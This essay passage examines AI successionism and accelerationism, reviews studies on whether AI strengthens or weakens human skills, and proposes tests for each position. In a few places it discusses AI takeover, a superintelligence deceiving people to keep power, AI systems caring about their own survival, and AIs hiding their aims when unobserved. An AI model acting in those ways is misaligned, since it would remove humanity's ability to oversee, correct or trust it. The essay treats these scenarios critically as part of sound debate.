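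They wouldn't, but no child can overpower the rest of humanity, and the police can arrest an adult who does serious harm. The image of chains also misdescribes where an AI's aims come from. Sutton himself says that a system without a goal has no sense of better or worse. In reinforcement learning, his field, designers normally supply the goal by choosing what to reward. If they refuse to choose carefully, the system is no freer, because it still gets whatever aims its training happens to produce.

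At the trial, Musk compared AI to a child for a different purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he said parents can't control a very smart child once it grows up, but can teach it to be honest and good. Patel said much the same to Sutton, who asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel replied that people disagree about morality but still give their children a decent education. Sutton then accepted that teaching general principles could make good outcomes more likely.

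### Whether AIs would be our heirs

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea that AIs are our descendants. It contrasts the evolution of chimpanzee-like apes into humans with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The essay favours a future for our actual descendants even if it came more slowly and contained less total good, but grants that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost inevitable.

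The llama story is effective because it removes violence and is still disturbing, but it leaves out culture. A llama that had grown up with chimps, learned everything they knew and loved them would be more like an adopted child, and adopted children are real heirs. It isn't clear whether an AI would be more like that llama or the one in the story. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that a researcher at a major AI company said human extinction would be acceptable because AIs have trained on human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. But a library also contains human text, and it wouldn't keep the human spirit alive if nobody were left to read it.

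Some people hope to avoid replacement by becoming the successors themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want posthumans who are "extensions of us", perhaps through uploading. Torres considers this another way of ending our species. Moravec's surgeon might preserve a person, if a copied brain is still the same person, but would not preserve people who declined the operation.

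### What a successor would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to say what would make it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. He contrasts a galaxy of robots who have their own art, politics and monuments and remember us fondly with one full of paperclips, made by a machine that feels nothing and has erased every record of us.

Alexander would want a successor to be conscious before he could be comfortable with it, and he would prefer many distinct individuals to a single hive mind. He also hopes it would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these might come with almost any goal, since even an AI built to make paperclips would need physics, but others might not, since music, for example, may be a by-product of the way human brains happen to work. He doesn't expect people to keep up with AI by merging with it.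 In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years, but now the human adds nothing.

Alexander then supposes that a successor meets all these conditions. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens were coming to kill us and take the Earth. Wanting to survive an attack isn't prejudice, so a successor must also not take over by force.

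Consciousness matters most, because without it there would be nobody to enjoy anything the successor achieved. Nick Bostrom has called such a world a "Disneyland without children". The British cosmologist Martin Rees also makes his support conditional on consciousness in his interview with Faggella, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Nobody can currently establish whether an AI is conscious. We normally learn what other people feel partly from what they tell us, but an AI trained on human writing can describe pain or joy convincingly whether or not it feels anything. Scientists also disagree about whether consciousness needs a living body or only the right kind of information processing.

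### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who has interviewed Rees, Sutton and many others about what should come after humanity, calls an intelligence a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He has emphasised two criteria, consciousness and autopoiesis. By autopoiesis he means the ability to keep creating itself and to develop new powers and new kinds of value. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked what we should do if we are not the best carrier of consciousness. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

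The two criteria are better than raw intelligence because they would rule out an unconscious paperclip machine, but a conscious, inventive tyrant would meet both. Faggella's wider term for what should grow is "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things persist. Similar proposals tend to go wrong when someone tries to maximise the quantity they name. For example, by one standard mathematical measure of complexity, random noise is more complex than any symphony.

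Critics of successionism compare it to offering plastic trees, greener and more numerous than real ones, to someone who loves a forest. That person can be right to refuse without being able to list everything the plastic trees lack. A successionist can answer that some changes would improve a forest, such as taller trees, more kinds of animals and no ticks. That is a fair answer, but people can judge the improved forest by visiting it. To judge a successor in a similar way, we would need a way to get to know it before it replaced us.

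### Who may choose for everyone

Even a worthy successor might have no right to take our place. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and Torres claims that nearly all of them do not want AI to take over. Torres cites no survey for this, but certainly nobody has asked most of them. Over drinks at the symposium, a biologist told Vox that only a select group of people would make it through the transition to a merged species.

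Sutton's own principles seem to forbid such a choice. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants. He was criticising people who want to control AI, but building a replacement for people over their objections is at least as aggressive. Sutton also said that most people have never had any influence over atom bombs or nation states, and Faggella's interview *Richard Sutton* is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Both points may be true, but people's lack of a say over the bomb is a reason to want a better arrangement for AI.

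Consent is less of a problem if succession is gradual. If people chose to have fewer children over several centuries, while AIs did more of the world's work and treated the remaining humans well, nobody's rights would have to be violated. But people could drift into this outcome through a series of convenient decisions without ever having wanted it, so they would need chances to change course.

In Vox, Sigal Samuel rejects the idea of a more valuable species by asking "more valuable to whom?" She argues that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to people who claim to speak for the universe, but it doesn't show that humans should always come first, because conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too.

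Many people who don't want humanity to disappear still expect AI to take charge, an idea now known as handoverism. Teslo reports that Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably had the right aims. Amodei has denied wanting a handover, but Connor Williams (2026) doubts the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Mowshowitz complains that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan.

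### Carlsmith on yielding

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the appeal of yielding more seriously than most people who worry about AI. He opened his 2024 series of essays, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures so unlike himself, even though the bears did not return his love. He wants people to approach AIs with some of the same openness, because AIs may turn out to matter morally.

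Carlsmith also thinks distrust can go too far. People who fear AI often argue that a mind with slightly wrong values and unlimited power would make a worthless world. He points out that the same reasoning applies to other humans, whose values also differ from ours, so someone who followed it consistently would trust nobody and try to control everything. Carlsmith calls this controlling impulse yang and the impulse to let go yin, and thinks a good civilisation needs both.

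Carlsmith's alternative draws on the way people with different values already live together, through tolerance, respect for boundaries and shared power. It keeps much of what is attractive in Sutton's view, including the hope of cooperating with AIs as fellow citizens. But tolerance has to be mutual, so it gives people no reason to submit to an AI that won't leave them alone. Unlike Land, who hopes for an inhuman intelligence whatever it does to us, Carlsmith still wants people to help steer the future. He later told Faggella, in the interview *Joe Carlsmith*, that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

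### Why a successionist should not hurry

Someone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to check that an AI is worthy before handing over power. People who wait too long can still hand it over later, but they probably couldn't take it back from a superintelligence that had deceived them.

A simple calculation also supports patience. If a worthy successor's civilisation would last a billion years, a century's delay would take away one ten-millionth of that time. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting such a successor by more than one in ten million. Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

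A successionist's best reason for haste is that humans might destroy themselves before building a successor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that there was about a 1 in 30 chance of an engineered pandemic destroying humanity's future within a century, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war doing so. At those rates, ten years of delay would add roughly one third of a percentage point of risk. Ord's guess for AI was 1 in 10, so if the delay reduced that to 9 per cent, it would remove about three times as much risk as it added. A successionist might start with a lower figure for AI, because some takeovers would count as successes, and all these numbers are guesses. Even so, to justify haste, a successionist would have to show that ten more years of research would hardly improve our chances of building the right successor.

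Alexander reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. He doesn't expect a successor he would be comfortable with to appear by default, and he thinks making one takes the same kind of work as making an AI people could trust with humanity's fate. On that view, Page and the people he called speciesists should want the same research.

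## Does AI enlarge or shrink human powers?

Andreessen promises AI that makes people themselves more capable, so he can't be content, as a successionist can, if people matter less and less. Max More likewise wanted people to integrate technology with their own will. Unlike most vitalist claims, promises of this kind can be tested and found false.

The claim that AI enlarges human powers means that people with access to AI become more skilled, more inventive, more daring or more self-directed than they would have been without it. Testing this requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't, since both groups will change over time anyway. Researchers also need to distinguish what the person can do from what the tool can do, because a forklift lets its driver lift a tonne without making the driver stronger. The clearest test is to take the AI away for an hour and see what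 the person can do.

If AI is always at hand, perhaps only what people can do with it matters. Plato has Socrates complain that writing will ruin people's memories, but few readers would now give up books for a better memory. This is a good argument for anyone who mainly wants results, but a vitalist can use it only where the person adds something. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The teams did better on tasks that involved creating something. But the AI in those experiments was far weaker than today's, so people may add even less now.

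### Go players after AlphaGo

The best evidence for the claim comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed sooner from the sequences in earlier recorded games, and their new moves were more often good.

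Players seem to have picked up some of the reasoning behind the programs' moves, rather than just memorising them. When the researchers left out every human move that matched the program's choice, the remaining moves had still improved sharply.

The study compares players before and after the programs appeared, without a comparison group that had no access to them. It also doesn't establish whether novelty caused the improvement. Everyone may be using a previously unseen move within a month, so more novelty doesn't necessarily mean more variety between players.

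An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional Go games played from 2015 to 2019. Play improved once professionals could run strong programs themselves, and younger players improved most.

The rules probably helped. Professionals study with a program at home but can't use one during a match, so they have to understand its moves well enough to play without it.

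Better play didn't make everyone more ambitious. Most of Lee's colleagues kept playing, but he retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, there would be an entity he could not defeat.

### Students who learn with AI

Research on education comes closest to a fair test, because teachers can give AI to students at random and then test them without it. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in schools and found only 52 with strong causal evidence. In March, the AI Hub for Education, which keeps the collection, had counted 20 such papers. Many of the 52 studies are small, most of those on students took place in universities, and only five tested AI tools on American schoolchildren.

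Some results are encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both afterwards and a week later. Their unaided writing became clearer but no better overall. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found that 58 high-school students remembered more neuroscience from an interactive AI textbook than from a static one, both immediately and three to seven days later. The AI textbook also had quizzes and feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI explanations.

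In the largest of the encouraging trials, which ran for five months, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high-school students the same AI tutor for a Python course. For some students, the system also chose practice problems to suit how they were working. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI, enough to move an average student past about 6 per cent of the class. This shows that adaptive practice helps, but because everyone had the tutor, the trial didn't test whether having an AI tutor is better than having none.

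Other students learned less because AI did the work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students without one, then 17 per cent lower on an exam where no one had a chatbot. A second version, which gave hints written by teachers instead of answers, largely prevented the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

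Students sometimes learn more from ready answers than from hints. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that 199 American college students learned more from an immediate answer and explanation than from a chatbot that offered encouragement and hints first. Several other trials found no benefit from AI tutors. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand something than those who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. That pattern is partly a guess. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had AI draft the essay. But the students chose how to use it, and more curious students may have chosen explanations.

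Students are also poor judges of whether AI helps them learn. In several trials, they enjoyed working with AI more, or found the work easier, without learning more.

### Essays and memory

The experiment that got the most attention provides weaker evidence than its publicity suggests. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither, while caps recorded the electrical activity in their brains. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people using ChatGPT could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group also showed weaker connections between brain regions.

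People naturally forget sentences they didn't write, and a brain doing less work shows less activity. So the results show that participants had handed over much of the writing, but not that their abilities had declined. Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. That is too few to say much about lasting effects.

### Doctors who got used to help

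A study of Polish doctors is more worrying, since it concerns experts with a skill that saves lives. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in four centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without the AI. The doctors found one in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

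The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the machine pointing things out.

The study's own figures give a reason for doubt, however. When doctors used the AI in those later months, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. Unless the AI made them worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired, or the patients may have been different. The study had no comparison centres without AI. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

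If the loss was real, it is consistent with the results from Go. Go professionals practise with AI and then compete without it, whereas these doctors had AI help during the examination and little reason to learn what it was detecting.

### More ideas, and more of the same ones

AI can make each person more inventive while making the group as a whole less so. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some got no help, while others could see either one idea from GPT-4 or up to five. About 600 readers judged the stories without knowing who had received help. They rated stories about 8 per cent more novel when the writer had access to five ideas, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were more alike than the rest.

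Writers who use the same model will tend to get similar suggestions, though different models or better instructions might reduce the problem. The study's stories were only about eight sentences long, so it provides little evidence about novelists.

Science shows a similar pattern on a large scale. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But the research that used AI covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower. Scientists who take up new tools may be more ambitious to begin with, so AI may not explain all of the difference in output. AI may also draw scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, which would disappoint anyone who wants it to help people explore the unknown.

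### Whether people still choose for themselves

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested something closer to self-direction. They offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, though none had, and that B held $3 only if the AI expected them to take only B. Their choice could not change what was in B, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more.

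In a study of 601 people, about 15 per cent gave up a dollar by taking only box B when they thought a random device had filled it. When they thought an AI had predicted their choice, 42 to 45 per cent did so. In a study of 200 people, the shares were 26 and 41 per cent. In a third study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results. Among those for whom the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, 31 per cent still took only box B in the last round.

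Leaving the dollar isn't necessarily foolish, because someone might treat their own choice as evidence of what a good predictor had foreseen. Philosophers have defended that reasoning for decades. But with these prizes, leaving the dollar pays only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the larger study had no information about the AI's accuracy, and on average they guessed about 62 per cent. So even by this reasoning, the typical participant should have taken both boxes.

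The experiment doesn't show that AI has a unique influence on people. In a fourth study, 303 people considered imaginary situations such as a job interview, and a human expert's predictions influenced them somewhat more than an AI's. The participants, 1,305 in all, were also playing for a few dollars, and those who liked taking risks were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar, so that choice doesn't seem timid. The finding matters mostly because AI can give people predictions about themselves far more often than any expert could.

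In a trial in Turkey, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary-school teachers an AI tool, which the teachers used mainly to produce materials that they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. This suggests AI can affect people's motivation even when someone else is using it.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a good field for studying what happens to ambition when machines overtake the best people. Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* reports that in July 2026 Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told an international congress that AI had caused "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Four weeks later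 it released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859.

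Some mathematicians felt that their work had lost its purpose. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to, though he might do it for pleasure. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left his university for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience's anger.

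Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The October release included an AI proof of it. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her messages from that night in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction alien, but she still sounded hopeful. She suspected that a more natural proof existed, imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, and thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the machines.

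Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, thinks the race to be first to solve famous problems is over, but that mathematics will continue. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026), he points out that chess programs gave players everywhere access to expert preparation and produced the most international generation of top players yet. He now hopes for larger projects that would take too long by hand, such as putting more of physics on a rigorous footing. His proposal to attempt more because of AI is the best support that mathematics gives to the vitalist claim.

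Buckmaster also says the comparison with chess fails because people pay to watch humans play chess, but nobody will watch two great mathematicians race to prove a theorem. He thinks what remains is human understanding, since a computer could certify that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still leave people wondering why. Tao argues similarly in his slides *Math 2.0* (2026) that solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable goals, and that it worked because proofs were scarce.

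William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real work is to advance human understanding. So mathematicians did not start valuing understanding only after losing the contest with AI. It is harder to say whether people can keep understanding what AI produces. When Aaronson wrote in October, hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. By late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expected that understanding them might take years.

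In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026) remembers fellow students who could follow new ideas, but more slowly than the best in the class. Nearly all of them gave up on research. Now, he writes, every mathematician will learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. He still wants the field to grow, but those students' experience suggests how AI could shrink people's ambitions without damaging their abilities.

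Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the community's responses on two blogs generally positive, while Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, had to argue that his colleagues should not be sad. It is hard to say which mood is more common, and people who write blog posts are not a fair sample of a profession. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), says he fears for his job, but he would rather preserve people's ability to understand mathematics than keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

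Some complaints are about the companies more than the technology. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the AI industry and their field. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives people a reason to keep their best ideas secret. If they did, mathematicians could become less inventive as a group even though each had a more powerful assistant.

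### Whether people proved more or less

More mathematics got done in 2026 than in any other year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. The share of results led by humans has surely dropped, because AI produced so many, but this total doesn't show whether their number rose or fell.

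We have a baseline for one set of problems, those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that between January 2024 and August 2025, the main website tracking these problems changed the status of 111 from "open" to "solved". Some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list, so even this count is an imperfect measure of how fast people were working.

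Newer results are even harder to sort. In November Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that quantum computers can check certain proofs as well with two messages as with many. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this would have been one of the top results of 2025 in its field, but within days he had to remind himself that it had happened. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson reports that they said AI had generated the main ideas and that their part was to check, simplify and clarify them. All these people are mathematically skilled and got more done with AI, but a list of their papers doesn't show whether they are now better mathematicians.

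The Go studies suggest one reason for concern. As djbinder notes, Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines get, while a proved theorem stays proved. The rules of Go also still require people to play without help, but mathematics has no such requirement outside exams.

### What nobody has measured yet

Most of the education trials lasted hours or weeks, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence about whether gains persist in the long run. The harms are just as uncertain, because nobody has followed children who grew up with capable AI into adult life, or randomly given AI to working professionals and then tested their unaided skill several years later. AI also changes faster than researchers publish. Chung's trial came out in 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people may hand over much more work to an assistant that can finish a whole research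 project.

The largest gap in the evidence is on daring, given how much vitalists care about it. No large study seems to have tested whether people who use AI take on harder problems, leave safe jobs to start companies, or keep going for longer after a failure, though researchers could study all three. Self-direction also needs better measures than a choice between two boxes. For example, researchers could study whether people still set their own goals after years of asking an assistant what to do next.

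Shin's team could compare players across 71 years because the Go world had long kept records of its games. Few other professions have such a record of what their members could do without AI, and they would have to start keeping one before everybody gets used to working with it.

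## What the six arguments share and what evidence would test them

Only some of the six arguments depend on the promise that AI makes people more capable. Records of what people can do without AI would test that promise. The arguments also differ over what to value, what will happen, and whether humans need to be present for it.

| Case | What it values | Main factual premise | Forecast | Must humans survive? | Speed or direction? |
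|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nietzsche | Greatness and self-overcoming | Comfort weakens the capacity for greatness | Without a higher goal, people become last men | Until something higher exists | Direction, apart from one unpublished note |
| Marinetti | Speed, struggle and novelty | New machines make new kinds of art possible | Each generation will throw out the last | Yes, to drive the machines | Speed |
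| Land | Intelligence without limit | Markets and technology reinforce each other | Machines will escape human control | No | Speed |
| Verdon and e/acc | Persistence, captured energy and intelligence | Physics and selection favour whatever captures more energy | Societies that slow down will die out | No, though he hopes for symbiosis | Speed |
| Andreessen | Growth, ambition and human mastery | Technology is the only lasting source of growth | Societies that stop growing will decay | Yes | Speed |
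| Successionists | The most capable or worthiest minds | Human intelligence is not a ceiling | AI will become the leading form of intelligence | Not necessarily | Direction |

All six place something above comfort and safety, and all treat standing still as a failure. They agree on little else.

Nietzsche and Sutton describe an outcome without saying how soon it should come. Marinetti loved speed for itself, and Land thinks the process needs no further purpose. Only Verdon and Andreessen give practical reasons to hurry. They say that slow societies lose to fast ones, that delay causes deaths, and that a society without growth falls into internal conflict.

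Andreessen lists Nietzsche, Marinetti, Land and Beff Jezos among his patron saints, but they couldn't all get what they want. Andreessen hopes for 50 billion people or more who always remain the masters of their machines. Land expects the machines to escape. Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If people lose control of AI, Land will have been right and Andreessen wrong, so evidence for one is evidence against the other.

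The arguments also differ on whether the future is settled. Andreessen ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. Sutton calls succession inevitable, and Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. Andreessen's appeal to duty and Sutton's certainty therefore undermine each other when combined.

### Findings that would help or hurt each argument

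Nietzsche's main factual claim is that cultures which treat comfort as the highest good lose the capacity for greatness. Historians could test this by comparing secure and dangerous periods in places of similar wealth. His claim would look stronger if the secure periods regularly produced fewer lasting works of art and science, and weaker if they produced more. But the comparison could not show that greatness matters more than comfort.

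The best Futurist argument was that people should welcome new things before their worth is proven. We can test this against early reviews. If audiences usually disliked the works that later generations valued most, that would support Marinetti. If most lasting works pleased people from the start, waiting for proof does less harm than he thought. Historical evidence cannot settle whether the beauty of struggle outweighs pity for its victims.

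Land predicts that advanced minds will end up valuing intelligence above everything else. Researchers could give many AI systems different goals, let them revise those goals, and see which goals they ended up with. If the systems came to seek intelligence for its own sake whatever goals they started with, that would support his prediction. If they kept their original goals or drifted in many directions, that would support the orthogonality thesis. Neither result would affect his claim that human opinion of the outcome doesn't count.

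Verdon wrote in the 2022 notes that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligence, which is clever but feels nothing, because conscious minds will outcompete it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on LessWrong, calls this a central crux. If Verdon is right, a future run by the most capable machines would at least include conscious beings. Evidence that conscious systems can do things unconscious ones cannot would support his claim, which would be weakened if a machine outdid people at everything while lacking whatever consciousness turns out to require. Scientists can't run either test until they agree on what consciousness requires. Even then, the results would not show that lasting a long time and capturing energy are good.

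The most useful evidence for testing Andreessen's argument from stagnation would show whether people in many countries become more hostile to one another whenever income per person stalls, even where everyone's share stays the same. If they do, that would support his argument. Ten years in which AI raised output while most people's wages fell would damage it. Researchers can partly test his belief that people are better off being useful than being looked after by asking whether they are happier that way, but he would probably hold it even if they weren't.

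Successionists need a reliable test of consciousness. Their case would be considerably stronger if an AI passed it and also treated weaker creatures well when it thought nobody was watching. If more capable systems proved better at hiding their aims, there would be less reason to trust any successor. Neither finding would settle whether a wiser successor could make up for the loss of humanity, which would remain a matter of judgement.

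### What the holders say would change their minds

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen complained that people who fear AI don't say what would falsify their hypothesis. The complaint is fair, and he should meet the same standard. In his manifesto, published four months later, he praises the scientific method and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's preference for questions that can't be answered over answers that can't be questioned, but he doesn't name any finding that would make him want slower AI.

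Verdon is more open to argument. He told Hsu that he wants people to challenge him and that he no longer believes in pure decentralisation. He also said that having no regulation is best "for now", until people figure out how the technology works. This leaves room for rules later, though he didn't say what discovery would justify them. If AI systems came to care about their own survival, Christiano would want to slow down, but Verdon would want people to stop threatening to unplug them.

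Some successionists set the clearest conditions. Martin Rees thinks people should step aside only for conscious machines, and Faggella wants successors that can also create new kinds of value. Land defines capital so that any success counts in its favour. Marinetti lived through the war he had called for and lost friends in it, but he kept praising war.

### Testing a value

No measurement can refute a value, but people can discover that they don't hold a value they claimed to hold, or that they hold it only up to a point.

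One way is to check whether their statements fit together. Verdon told Hsu that capturing free energy is the best measure of civilisation, that he is trying to maximise "the coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it lasts, and that intelligence is "the ultimate good". Advancing one of these goals may not advance the others. A civilisation that wanted to last as long as possible might burn its fuel slowly, and one with very efficient computers could have more intelligence while using less energy. Verdon also said he would rather die than let a world government use AI to control everyone. He expects such a government to stagnate and fall to the next big asteroid, but he would surely still hate it even if it lasted a billion years. To his credit, he evidently values freedom as well as persistence, but he can't derive the value of freedom from thermodynamics.

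Another test is whether people who make these arguments would also admire a struggle against AI. Hsu described the history behind Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which superintelligent machines almost take over, people fight a huge war against them, and building a thinking machine becomes punishable by death. Humans then spread across the galaxy and remain the central figures in their own history. The war involves the danger, sacrifice and willpower that Marinetti prized, so someone who values struggle and human greatness should find much to admire in it. If they are only horrified, they probably value freedom or new technology more than struggle.

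People who oppose faster AI development should also test their case by reversing it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 that anyone who objects to increasing something should ask whether they would like less of it and, if not, why the present amount is right. Opponents of faster AI development should be able to say whether they want it slower than it is now or, if not, explain why the current pace is right.

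Another test is whether advocates would accept the result if other people made the decision and the advocates bore the consequences. Andreessen condemns experts for "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences". AI developers aren't totally insulated, because a machine that killed everyone would kill them too. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that participants in a successful launch might gain more than their share of the profit and glory. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A founder's willingness to bet his own life is therefore poor evidence that the bet is good for everybody else. For Andreessen, the test is whether he would still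 praise leaps into the unknown if government planners in Beijing were taking them and he had no say.

### Whether admiration is evidence of worth

Many people feel awe at the thought of minds spreading across the galaxy, and some take the feeling as a sign that such a future would be good.

Admiration is sometimes good evidence. People often recognise a brave or generous act before they can explain what was good about it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory on this, in which people learn what goodness is by studying those they admire. But she counts only admiration that survives reflection, because people also admire frauds and bullies until they know more about them.

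The awe that AI inspires is close to what philosophers call the sublime. Edmund Burke argued in 1757 that people find the sublime in things that could terrify them, such as storms and huge mountains, so long as the danger isn't too near. On his account, awe is a response to size and power, so it gives little information about whether the powerful thing is good. Immanuel Kant agreed in 1790 that the spectator has to be safe, but he thought that when a storm awes us, we are really admiring our own ability to stand by our principles against something that could crush us. If he was right, awe at a vast machine is partly admiration for human character, so it is hardly a reason to give that character up.

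Kant even found something sublime in war, if armies fought it in an orderly way and respected civilians' rights. He complained that a long peace makes people commercial, selfish, cowardly and soft, which sounds a lot like the last man. But five years later he published a plan for perpetual peace, so he could see grandeur in war and still think people should abolish it.

Beauty and harm can also occur together. Thomas Farrell, an American general who watched the first atomic explosion in 1945, wrote that its light had the beauty great poets dream about. He may well have been right, but the light's beauty was no help in deciding whether to drop the bomb on a city.

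David Hume was more hopeful about taste. He thought critics' verdicts deserve trust if the critics are sensitive, experienced and free of prejudice, and if people in different countries and centuries come to agree with them, as they have about Homer. Admirers of machine civilisation do not meet this standard, because some of them own shares in the companies building it and nobody has experienced it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that aesthetic judgement requires first-hand experience. Anyone who calls a future civilisation beautiful is judging a description of it, which may leave out whatever would spoil its beauty.

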